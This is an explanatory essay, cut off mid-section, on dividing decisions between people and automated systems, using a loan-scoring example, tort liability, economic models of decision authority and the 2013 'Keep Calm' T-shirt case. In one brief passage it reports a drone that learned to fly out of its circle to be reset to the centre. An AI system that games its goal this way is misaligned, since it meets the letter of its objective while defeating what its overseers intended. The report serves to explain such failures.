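# Dividing decisions between people and machines, and who answers when automation causes harm

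## What changes when a machine makes part of a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to do some or all of the work in a decision that a person would otherwise make alone. Banks use it to score borrowers, advertising platforms to choose who sees an advertisement, and carmakers to steer and brake cars. People usually keep some of the work, and handing over the rest changes who could have foreseen a bad result, who could have stopped it, and who has to answer for it.

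In a hypothetical case, a bank buys credit-scoring software from an outside firm. The software estimates the chance that each applicant will default and recommends whether to approve the loan. A clerk looks at the screen and clicks "approve" or "refuse" about a hundred times a day, spending less than five minutes on each application. A woman who picks fruit in summer and works at a ski resort in winter asks for $10,000 to replace her van. She has never missed a payment. The software puts her risk of default at 20 percent and recommends refusal, and the clerk refuses. The estimate is far too high because the firm trained the software almost entirely on people with monthly salaries, and the weeks between her jobs count against her as unemployment.

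### The parts of a decision

In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide any human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcomes. In their example of a visit to the doctor, X-rays and blood tests are the data, "treatment A should lead to result X" is a prediction, and working out whether that result is worth having for a patient of this age and family situation is judgment. A slightly more detailed breakdown helps to trace who did what at the bank.

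| Part | In the loan case | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Profitable lending with few defaults | The bank's managers |
| Gathering information | Records of past loans; the application form | The software firm; the bank |
| Predicting | A 20 percent chance of default | The software, as the firm trained it |
| Weighing | How bad a default is, compared with a wrong refusal | Whoever set the cut-off |
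| Choosing | Approve or refuse | The clerk |
| Acting | Paying out the money or sending the refusal | The bank's back office |
| Checking | Comparing results with predictions | Possibly nobody |

When a machine makes part of a decision, people can easily lose the ability to check whether the decision was right. A bank learns which of its approved loans go bad, but never whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

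Weighing is easy to overlook for a different reason. It can be built into a software setting. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, treat judgment as the effort of working out what each possible result would be worth. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that goes bad. If the chance of default is p, lending is profitable when (1 − p) × 1,000 is greater than p × 6,000, which is true for any p below about 14 percent. At 20 percent, the fruit picker is refused. Now suppose the managers also count each wrongly refused customer as a $1,000 loss. The break-even point rises to 25 percent, and with the same 20 percent prediction she gets the loan for her van. If the firm ships the software with a cut-off of 14 percent and nobody at the bank changes it, an engineer at the firm has done the bank's weighing, perhaps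 without realising.

The four parties in this case recur wherever machines share in decisions. The software firm is the *maker*, which designs, trains or builds the system. The bank is the *deployer*, which uses the system on other people. The clerk is the *operator*, who uses or supervises the system while it runs. The applicant is the *affected person*. One company can be both maker and deployer, as when a bank builds its own scoring model. More companies can also be involved. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a market in which one company supplies a language model, another builds a software agent on it, and a third party puts that agent to work.

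The clerk holds *decision authority*, the right to make the final choice, regardless of who supplied the information. How much control this gives the clerk depends on having the powers, time, context and skills to question the machine. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) sketches a bank where a loan officer also has the final say, but considers circumstances such as a recent job change and can suspend the system if it shows signs of bias. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for software that ranks households for humanitarian aid, puts the division of labour in writing. The machine predicts, ranks and builds a queue, but may never reject anyone by itself, while a person sets the weights, judges and can veto. The clerk in the invented case has neither these powers nor a written division of labour. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a warning that people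 in such posts often "rubber stamp" what the algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. It adds that some follow the computer's advice to limit their own responsibility.

A dispute in Germany illustrates this gap between having the right to choose and actually choosing. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and the broad method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The banks had the authority to approve applicants with low scores, but a German court had found that they almost always refused them. On those facts, the EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score was already a "decision" under the EU's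 data protection law, which forbids fully automated decisions with significant effects on a person unless an exception applies. Part of its reasoning was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would owe one but generally lack the information to give it.

### Surprising, foreseeable, preventable

Nobody at the bank or the software firm wanted to turn away a good customer, and nobody predicted that this woman would be refused. The decision to refuse her is a *surprising outcome*, meaning a result that nobody involved intended or specifically predicted. We can conclude very little about fault from this, because somebody may still have had reason to expect a result that surprised everyone.

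An outcome is *foreseeable* when a reasonable person in that position would have anticipated that kind of outcome, even if they would not have anticipated the exact course of events. Foreseeability therefore depends on the person's position. The firm's engineers knew that their training records contained few seasonal workers, and a reasonable engineer would expect poor estimates for people whom the records barely cover. The clerk saw only a number on a screen, so the refusal was foreseeable to the firm but not to the clerk. If the firm had tested the software on seasonal workers and found no problem, and the error had come from a later change that nobody could have known about, the refusal would have been unforeseeable to both.

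An outcome is *preventable* when someone had the information, time, authority and means to avoid it. The clerk had the authority and could have acted with one click, but didn't have the information. The firm could have prevented the refusal by collecting better records or warning its customers. The bank could have sent everyone with irregular income to a specialist.

Now change the facts. After six months the clerk has noticed that seasonal workers with clean records keep getting refused. The next such refusal is foreseeable to the clerk. But in this version the bank has locked the system so that overturning a recommendation takes a regional manager's signature, and the manager never signs. The clerk can see the harm coming and can do nothing about it. (Handing the power back would not be a sure cure. Discussing lenders who may overrule a model, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports evidence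 that most overrides either do no better than chance or favour groups that already have an advantage.)

This separation predates software. In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster badly adjusted the lines of some barges moored at a Manhattan pier. Six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller holed one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and was still away. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose if he had been aboard, since there was no reason to think the two men would have listened to him. But he could have prevented the sinking by finding the leak and calling to two nearby tugs that had pumps. The court therefore treated the collision and the sinking as separate harms and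 divided the damages accordingly.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things, and arguments about automation often switch between them. The philosopher Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), uses the example of a guest who knocks over a valuable vase. The guest is *causally responsible* if their movement played a part in the breakage. On a common analysis that Duff sets out, *moral responsibility* also requires control and knowledge. The guest is therefore not to blame if they stumbled because a child ran into them, or if they opened a door onto a vase that they did not know, and had no reason to know, someone had just put behind it. Control and knowledge are closely related to whether harm was preventable and foreseeable, which is why those two ideas matter so much once a machine has taken over part of the work.

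Duff also separates being answerable from being liable to blame. If I drive into your parked car, you can expect an explanation from me before you know whether I was at fault, and a good explanation clears me. The fruit picker can likewise expect the clerk to explain the refusal. "The screen showed 20 percent and I had no way to look behind it" may be a good enough answer to clear the clerk, and she can then demand an explanation from the bank and the software firm. The clerk looks guiltier than this because of the job title. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose scheme *Hart on Responsibility* examines, kept a separate category for role-responsibility, which a ship's captain has simply by being captain. A loan approver is responsible for loans in that sense, whether or not the approver could have known or done anything about a particular one.

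*Legal responsibility* exists where a court or a statute attaches a consequence to the harm, and it need not match moral blame. Duff writes about criminal law, where a conviction condemns the person, so convicting someone who was not at fault looks unjust. Tort law, by contrast, is the body of rules on compensation for wrongful or injurious acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists punishment, compensation and deterrence among tort law's purposes, and either of the last two can be a reason to make a blameless party pay. The three forms of liability below are as American courts apply them.

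**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by taking less than reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service, an injured person must ordinarily show that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, that they suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. To prove causation, they must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two was direct enough, which usually limits the defendant's liability to injuries they could reasonably anticipate. (The place of foreseeability in this sequence is disputed; Steenson (2023) notes that an influential 2010 restatement of tort law removes it from the question of duty.) The fruit picker's negligence claim would probably fail, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence cases over purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier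 of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries where an AI model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Even then, a mistaken credit score might not qualify.

In the barge case, Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, which lawyers now call the *Learned Hand test*. P is the probability of the accident, L is the size of the loss if it happens, and B is the burden of the precaution that would avoid it. Reasonable care requires the precaution when B < P × L. In an example from Perry (2024), slowing down a bus costs $50 and spares pedestrians a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500,000 injury, an expected loss of $500. Since 50 is less than 500, a driver who keeps up speed is negligent. If the chance were one in twenty thousand, P × L would be only $25 and the driver would not have to slow down. Perry focuses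 on the costs that the test leaves out. If the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay costs patients $480 worth of treatment, the full cost of slowing down is $530, which is more than the benefit. A court that applies the traditional test still counts only the $50 and finds negligence. Automation adds a practical difficulty because somebody has to know P. For the scoring software, the firm that ran the tests is in a far better position to know P than the clerk, and each of them has a different B.

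**Strict liability** is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took care. The Hand test therefore has no bearing on who pays. Under a strict rule, the bus company would have to compensate the pedestrian even if slowing down would have cost more than the harm it was expected to prevent. American courts reserve such rules for particular situations, including abnormally dangerous activities. *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Whoever engages in them pays for the foreseeable harm they cause. Employers may similarly have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so a bank can be liable for a clerk's carelessness even if the bank itself was careful.

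**Product liability** is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. In the nineteenth century an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. *MacPherson v. Buick* removed that requirement early in the twentieth century, according to a history in Lawfare, an American legal publication. Today the injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. They need not show that the seller was careless. Gabison and Xian set out three kinds of defect. In software that runs a machine, a design defect would be present in every copy, a manufacturing defect might be one corrupted installation, and a warning defect would be a manual that omits the conditions in which the system fails. Liability is partly strict in name only, because judges assessing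 a design often compare it with alternatives the maker could have used, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Software is also hard to classify because it is partly a product and partly a service, and harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim.

People who divide a decision with a machine have several jobs to do in order. They first choose which parts the machine gets. They then find out what the system may do wrong and to whom, because nobody can guard against a harm they have no reason to expect. Next, they check that the person who is supposed to step in can do so, and only then does it make sense to choose who should bear the cost of the harms that still occur. After a harm, a court or an investigator has to establish who is legally answerable. Whether the party blamed could have prevented the harm is a separate question. Advertising platforms,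 recommendation systems, cars that a driver must supervise and cars with no driver each split the work differently, so each makes some of these jobs harder than others.

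## Deciding which decisions to give to the machine

In the loan example, the bank gave the forecasting to the software and the final choice to the clerk. Whether that was a sensible split depends on more than which of the two is more accurate, because a clerk who works beside a machine does not behave like a clerk who works alone. A bank that wanted to choose the split deliberately could go about it like this:

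1. Break the decision into parts, since a machine can take over some and leave others.
2. Compare the person and the machine on each part, using the same cases.
3. Work out what the person will still have to judge once the machine's forecasts are available.
4. Estimate how hard the person will work with the machine in place, both with and without the final say.
5. Test the combination against the person alone and the machine alone, and look for the cases where a person adds something.

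Researchers took up these steps in roughly that order, over about seventy-five years.

### People and machines compared

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Henneman, Frick and colleagues asked how people and machines should share the work of air traffic control. Engineers came to call the report's eleven comparisons of people and machines the *Fitts list*, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited it.

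| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
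| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list means a designer should give each function to whichever side does it better. Some of its entries are now out of date, and its 1951 authors had warned that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. Inductive reasoning, for instance, is listed as a human strength, but machine learning is a form of it. A more serious objection is that people and computers do not have fixed strengths. Handing a function to a computer changes what the person can do and creates new weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou (2011) trace this objection to Dekker and Woods in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

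The 1951 report anticipated much of this. It urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down, and it predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand. By 1962 Fitts was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend it as a simple theory that correctly predicts that engineers automate routine work. They may be right, but predicting what engineers automate does not settle what a bank should automate.

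Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treated automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. They graded automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, whereas the car industry's levels of driving automation rate a whole vehicle on one scale. The loan software scores high on analysis, somewhere in the middle on deciding because it recommends and the clerk confirms, and low on acting because the back office pays out the money. Grading each function separately lets the bank ask for more automation in one function without accepting it in all of them. For example, software could collect bank statements automatically while the choice stays entirely with the clerk.

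Such grades describe an arrangement but may not predict how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not capture what operators do in complex real systems. For example, clerks with the same formal role may read every file at one bank and none at another.

### Prediction and judgment

Economists approached the problem by asking which human work becomes more valuable as machines improve. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) define prediction as using known information to generate new information. In their account, people still have to supply judgment wherever nobody could write down all the payoffs in advance.

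Their model has a safe action and a risky one. Suppose refusing a loan is worth 5 to the bank, because it can invest the money safely elsewhere. A repaid loan is worth 8 and a loan that goes bad is worth 0. With no forecast, repayment and default are equally likely, so lending is worth 4 on average and the bank refuses. Now suppose some applications have a hidden feature that adds 4 to the value of a repaid loan, such as other business the customer will bring in, and others have a hidden drawback that subtracts 4.

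Without a forecast, the clerk can improve the decision only by spotting a hidden opportunity. This raises the average value of lending from 4 to 6, above the 5 from refusing, so the clerk approves a loan that the bank would have refused. Spotting a snag changes nothing, because the bank would have refused anyway. With a reliable forecast that the borrower will repay, lending is worth 8, so the bank approves the loan by default. The clerk can then improve the decision only by finding a snag, which cuts the loan's value to 4 and makes refusing the better choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result that better prediction makes people who can spot hidden opportunities less valuable and people who can spot hidden costs more valuable. A bank that installs good forecasting software should therefore expect to need different skills from its clerks, and may need to hire different people.

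In the same model, a mistaken forecast of default leaves the bank no worse off than having no forecast, because it would have refused the loan anyway. The fruit picker goes without her van, but the bank's payoffs don't include her loss. If the bank follows its own interest, it will assign its reviewers to the approvals and leave the refusals unchecked.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that a person can hand over a decision without meaning to. Someone responsible for many decisions cannot attend to all of them. When they stop paying attention to a decision, the machine has the real authority over it, even though they keep the formal right to choose.

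### How the final say affects effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when an organisation should give a machine the formal right as well. Their model adapts Aghion and Tirole's older model of bosses and subordinates. In the loan case, the bank, a clerk and a machine would face a set of possible deals with a customer, and all three would start with no information about what any deal is worth.

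The bank's favourite deal pays the bank B and the clerk βb. The clerk's favourite pays the clerk b and the bank αB. Other deals are bad enough for both that neither would choose a deal blindly, and doing nothing pays both zero. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the two sides' interests agree. If α is 0.9, the bank gets 90 percent of its best payoff from the clerk's favourite.

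The clerk chooses an effort level e, which is the chance of discovering what the deals are worth, and bears a personal burden g(e) that rises more and more steeply with effort. The machine discovers the same thing with probability E, its capability, at no extra cost, and it always picks out the deal the bank likes best. The bank assigns decision authority, then the clerk decides how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports its findings, and the other chooses.

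| Who has authority | Bank's payoff | Clerk's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| Machine | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

When the clerk has authority, the clerk chooses their favourite option if they find the answer, and otherwise accepts whatever the machine has found. When the machine has authority, the clerk's findings count only if the machine finds nothing.

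A clerk keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for the cost of that last bit of effort, the two conditions are:

- with the clerk in authority, (1 − βE)b = g′(e);
- with the machine in authority, (1 − E)b = g′(e).

When the clerk has authority, a successful search gains b but gives up the βb that the machine would have supplied with probability E. When the machine has authority, the clerk benefits from searching only if the machine fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. Because β is at most 1, the clerk works at least as hard with authority as without it. A more capable machine lowers effort in both cases, though with authority the drop is smaller when β is low, because the machine's choice is then worth less to the clerk.

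If B and b are 1, the cost of effort is e²/2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, then the marginal cost of effort is e. The clerk's effort is therefore 1 − 0.5E when the clerk has authority and 1 − E when the machine does. At E = 0.5, a clerk with authority chooses effort of 0.75, and the bank gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. If the machine has authority, the clerk's effort drops to 0.5 and the bank gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725.

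| Machine's capability E | Effort, clerk in authority | Bank's payoff | Effort, machine in authority | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.830 | 0.30 | 0.781 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

Authority should pass to the machine once E exceeds 0.875. But the bank does better with no machine at all until E reaches about 0.889, so a middling machine makes things worse whoever is in charge. The entire loss comes from reduced effort. If the clerk had gone on working flat out beside the machine with E = 0.5, the bank would have earned 0.95 under the machine's authority. (The January 2020 working paper also gives a shortcut formula for costs of this kind, in which the ratio of the two effort levels appears to be upside down. At E = 0.5 it would hand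 authority to the machine, which the payoffs contradict, so it is safer to calculate from the payoffs.)

The result that a middling machine does harm depends heavily on the clerk's cost of effort. If that cost is e²/2, a clerk working alone finds the right answer every time, so the machine can add nothing. If the cost doubles to e², the lone clerk succeeds only half the time and earns the bank 0.45. A machine with E = 0.5 then raises the payoff to 0.65 if the clerk keeps authority, and to about 0.61 if the machine takes it. The clerk still makes less effort, but the machine more than makes up for it. A bank therefore has to know how well its clerks do unaided before it can tell whether such a machine would help or harm.

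Athey and colleagues sort machines into four types by who should have authority and whether the organisation wants the machine to be as good as possible.

**Replacement AI** is reliable enough to hold authority, and the organisation wants to improve it further until it needs no person. The bottom row of the table is the limiting case.

**Augmentation AI** leaves authority with people. Every improvement in the AI helps because people don't reduce their effort much in response, as with the clerk whose effort cost is doubled.

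Under **Unreliable AI**, the machine has authority, but the organisation makes it less capable than it could be so that people stay attentive. This is never the best choice in the worked example. The bank's payoff falls and then rises as E grows, so the bank prefers either the most capable machine available or none. Weakening the machine could be the best choice if workers' attention jumps once errors become common enough.

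**Antagonistic AI** leaves authority with people but makes recommendations they dislike, so that they work harder to avoid accepting them. For the original clerk with E = 0.5, if half of the machine's finds are deals worth 0.8 to the bank and nothing to the clerk, the clerk's effort rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The bank's payoff rises from 0.80 to about 0.84, which is still less than it would earn without the machine. Athey gave a more natural example in an interview with Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school. Managers who like to hire people similar to themselves may read every application more carefully when an unbiased machine keeps recommending someone else, so that they can argue for the person they wanted. If the employer let the machine overrule them, they would have little reason to make that effort.

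### What the model leaves out

The payoffs B and b belong to the bank and the clerk, so they leave out harm to anyone else. Even a small harm can change who should have authority. At E = 0.9, the machine's authority is worth 0.909 to the bank and the clerk's is worth 0.900. Suppose each deal the machine picks costs an outsider 0.02, while the clerk's picks cost outsiders nothing. The machine's pick goes through in 90 percent of cases when it has authority and in about 40 percent when the clerk does. After subtracting the harm, the clerk's authority is worth slightly more, 0.892 against 0.891. The bank will ignore this harm unless something makes it pay, and the model doesn't include liability. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, add liability and find that holding the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor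 the system.

Athey and colleagues also assume that the clerk and the machine fail independently. With effort of 0.75 and E = 0.5, both miss in only one case in eight. But if they work from the same incomplete application form, they may miss the same things. In the extreme case where the machine never finds anything the clerk has missed, and the clerk works just as hard, the bank's payoff under the clerk's authority is 0.675 instead of 0.80. People may also not notice the overlap. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats a machine's recommendation as separate evidence even though it rests partly on facts the person has already considered. Such a clerk would feel more certain after seeing the score without having learned much.

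Another assumption is that the clerk knows E. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study workers who may be wrong about it and who have limited effort to spread over many projects. When workers judge the machine correctly, a larger AI system raises total output. When they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort from each project, and over some range a larger system lowers total output. When they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. So a bank takes a needless risk if it installs better software without telling its clerks how often that software fails.

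The bank in this model also cannot pay for effort. In practice it could offer a bonus, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the machine improves. Suppose that a clerk needs $1 to make up for the effort of checking a case, that a check catches every error, and that the bank can see only whether the final answer was right. If the machine errs once in 100 cases, checking raises the chance of a right answer by one percentage point. The bonus for a right answer must be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile, and the bank has to pay it on every case. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, the bonus must be at least $1,000. The article suggests using machines that are predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, so that people know where to look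 for errors.

Employers may have to pay more to motivate careful work even when AI makes the work easier. In the model in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), AI reduces the effort needed for careless work by more than the effort needed for careful work. Suppose careful work costs an employee $10 of effort and always succeeds, while careless work costs $4 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. An employer who pays only for success must offer at least $20 to get careful work, because the extra $6 of effort raises the employee's chance of being paid by only 30 percentage points. If AI cuts the two costs to $9 and $1, the gap widens to $8 and the necessary wage rises to nearly $27. Some employers will then settle for careless work.

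Reduced effort is not bad in itself. In the basic model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), the machine is fully reliable, the worker's skill is fixed, and the machine's help simply adds to the worker's effort. Effort falls and productivity rises, as when someone stops doing sums by hand. This no longer holds once the machine is unreliable or the worker's skill can change, which is close to the concern about pilots in the 1951 report. Itoh and Morita (2025), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority Revisited*, give a further reason to leave authority with people. When the person who chooses a project must also carry it out, delegating the choice to them can be worthwhile however competent the boss is. That would matter for a loan officer who has to manage the account after approving the loan, but it matters little for a clerk who only clicks "approve".

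### Splitting the work case by case

These models leave open how large the loss of effort is in practice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured it in an online fact-checking experiment. In July 2024 they had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the chance that each statement was true, and they could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that improved with accuracy. The researchers had first calibrated the estimates, so that about 70 percent of the statements marked "70 percent" were true.

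People did work less when the machine was confident. They spent about 40 percent less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated fifty-fifty. Even so, showing people the machine's estimate was best for every case that they decided. Athey and colleagues had shown that hiding some of the machine's output could improve accuracy if people's effort fell enough, but here it didn't fall that far. Agarwal and colleagues used these data to estimate how accurate various arrangements would be.

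| Arrangement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the machine | 67.3% |
| The machine decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the machine's estimate | 73.5% |
| The machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
| The machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

In September 2024 they tested their predictions on new participants, and the results for all five arrangements they tried came within 1.6 percentage points.

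When people had the final say on every case, they were almost no more accurate than the machine alone. They helped on uncertain cases, getting 62 percent right where the machine's estimate was no better than chance, but they lost nearly all of that advantage by overruling the machine when it was confident and usually correct. They did this mostly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Sorting the cases by the machine's confidence, and leaving only the uncertain ones to people, kept the benefit of their help and avoided most of the harm from their overruling. It then barely mattered whether people saw the machine's estimate, because an estimate near fifty-fifty contains little information.

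This is one experiment with casual workers, and its result fits the clerk who finds effort twice as burdensome, does poorly alone and gains from the machine. Skilled staff who do very well unaided have more to lose from using it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people given a less precise machine were more accurate overall. In the fact-checking task, human and machine errors overlapped little, with correlations of 0.2 or less between the two sets of assessments, but they might overlap much more if people and the machine read the same application form. The best split also changes as machines improve. When the researchers recalculated with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the machine decide everything.

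If the bank sorted applications by confidence, the software would decide the clear cases and send a clerk the ones near the cut-off, which was a 14 percent chance of default. The clerk might get those between 8 and 25 percent, with time set aside to read each file. The fruit picker, at 20 percent, would have her file read carefully. If the software had put her at 40 percent, it would have refused her automatically.

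Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate their machine because they had the right answer to every statement. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It may find that the software's estimates are accurate on average for approved customers and still not know whether an estimate of 40 percent is accurate for a seasonal worker. To find out, it would have to lend to some of the people the software would refuse.

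## Finding out in advance what an automated system may do

A bank that has decided which parts of a loan decision to automate still has to learn how the software may go wrong, and for whom. Nobody can list every mistake in advance, but a simple check would have revealed some surprising outcomes beforehand, as a small clothing company learned in 2013.

### The T-shirts nobody chose

Solid Gold Bomb, a Massachusetts company, sold T-shirts through Amazon with variations on the British wartime slogan "Keep Calm and Carry On". A script put words from a list into the slogan and posted each design for sale. The company printed a shirt only when someone ordered it, so a design that never sold cost almost nothing. In March 2013 people noticed that one design read "Keep Calm and Rape a Lot". The company apologised and blamed an automatic process, according to the BBC's *Amazon row over 'rape' T-shirt*.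 At noon the next day it still had 8,425 T-shirts on sale, including one that read "keep calm and knife her".

The founder, Michael Fowler, said in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* that he had started with 202,000 words, cut them to about 1,100, and used slightly more than 700 after dropping those that were too long or would have spoiled the look of the design. "Rape" was still on the list after this filtering for layout. Reading 700 words at three seconds each takes 35 minutes. Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM AND RAPE A LOT t-shirt* (2013) put the company's clothing listings on Amazon at 529,493, which would take 18 days to read at the same speed without a break. The trade site ChannelX (2013) argued that someone should have glanced down the word list.

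Checking each word separately would have missed some offensive slogans. "Hit" is harmless in "hit the beach" and violent in "hit her", and Fowler acknowledged that some words became offensive only in combination. If the script had ten possible endings, 700 words would make 7,000 slogans, which one person could read in about six hours. Fowler mentioned millions of combinations, but these included colours and sizes, which nobody needed to read.

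Pagliery (2013) reported in *Man behind 'Carry On' T-shirts says company is 'dead'* that Amazon closed the company's accounts and its weekend orders fell from about 800 to three. By June the company had shut down. "It's my fault," Fowler said in CNNMoney's *Controversial T-shirt destroys business* (2013). Nobody had intended or predicted the slogan, but anyone who fills a sentence with verbs from a dictionary can expect some ugly results. Fowler had the list of verbs and the time and authority to check it.

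### Where surprises come from

The script did what Fowler had written it to do, but its instructions did not rule out offensive slogans. Incomplete goals are a common source of surprises, and machine learning makes the omissions harder to spot because the system finds its own way of meeting the goal. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, retells the story of a drone that its trainers wanted to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and put it back in the middle. The drone learned that, from near the edge, the quickest way to the centre was to fly out of the circle.

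Other surprises come from conditions that differ from the training data. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* describes an image classifier that seemed to recognize wolves well until researchers discovered that it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would pass any test that used similar pictures but fail on a wolf in a summer field.

Using a system can change the conditions its predictions depend on. Selbst discusses a model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This pattern was real in the hospital's records, probably because people with asthma noticed breathing trouble early and doctors treated them urgently. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely wait would have taken away the treatment that made these patients low-risk.

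Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, warns that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may take actions that are safe one at a time but harmful together. The actions of separate systems can also combine to cause harm. Suppose the bank reports to a credit agency that it refused the fruit picker, and a second bank's software counts recent refusals as a sign of risk. The second bank refuses her partly because the first did, and a third bank then has two refusals to count. Each bank could test its own software thoroughly and never find the problem.

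These problems get worse when one system is used widely. A hundred clerks judging seasonal workers separately will make different mistakes, so an applicant who meets a harsh clerk can try another branch, but if every branch uses the same score, she gets the same wrong answer everywhere.

### Who is in a position to see it coming

How the bank and the software firm divide the work also determines what each can find out. Suppose 1 percent of applicants are seasonal workers, and the software recommends refusing 60 percent of them but 20 percent of everyone else. A clerk who handles 500 applications a week refuses about three seasonal workers among roughly a hundred refusals, and is unlikely to notice a pattern. In the same week, a bank with 200 such clerks refuses about 600 of 1,000 seasonal workers, compared with 200 at the rate for other applicants. Someone at the bank would easily notice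 the difference if they sorted the refusals by type of job.

A software firm that builds a lending system knows how few seasonal workers its training records contain, but it may not know that a bank using the system lends in a ski town, where many applicants work seasonally. Neither the firm nor the bank can judge how much harm to expect until they share this information.

The clerk's difficulty has a more basic cause than small numbers. Selbst separates AI that copies something people can do from AI that finds patterns people cannot see. A person can check whether a camera system has correctly labelled a dog or a bus, but a doctor cannot check in the same way when software suggests a rare disease the doctor had not considered. If the doctor could reliably tell when the software was wrong, there would be little reason to use it. People discover a missed diagnosis when it harms the patient,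 but they may never discover that a personalised treatment was the wrong choice, because they cannot learn how the same patient would have done on a different one.

Software that shows its reasons helps people catch some errors. Caruana and colleagues caught the asthma pattern because they had built a model that people could inspect, and because any doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, the doctors would have had no way to tell whether to believe it.

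### Looking for failures

The cheapest method is to list the hazards. People who know the work go through it step by step and write down what could go wrong, who would be hurt and how anyone would find out. Reading the T-shirt words is part of this method. It matters who takes part, because the list can contain only what somebody present thought of. A loan officer from the ski town would probably have asked about seasonal income at the first meeting.

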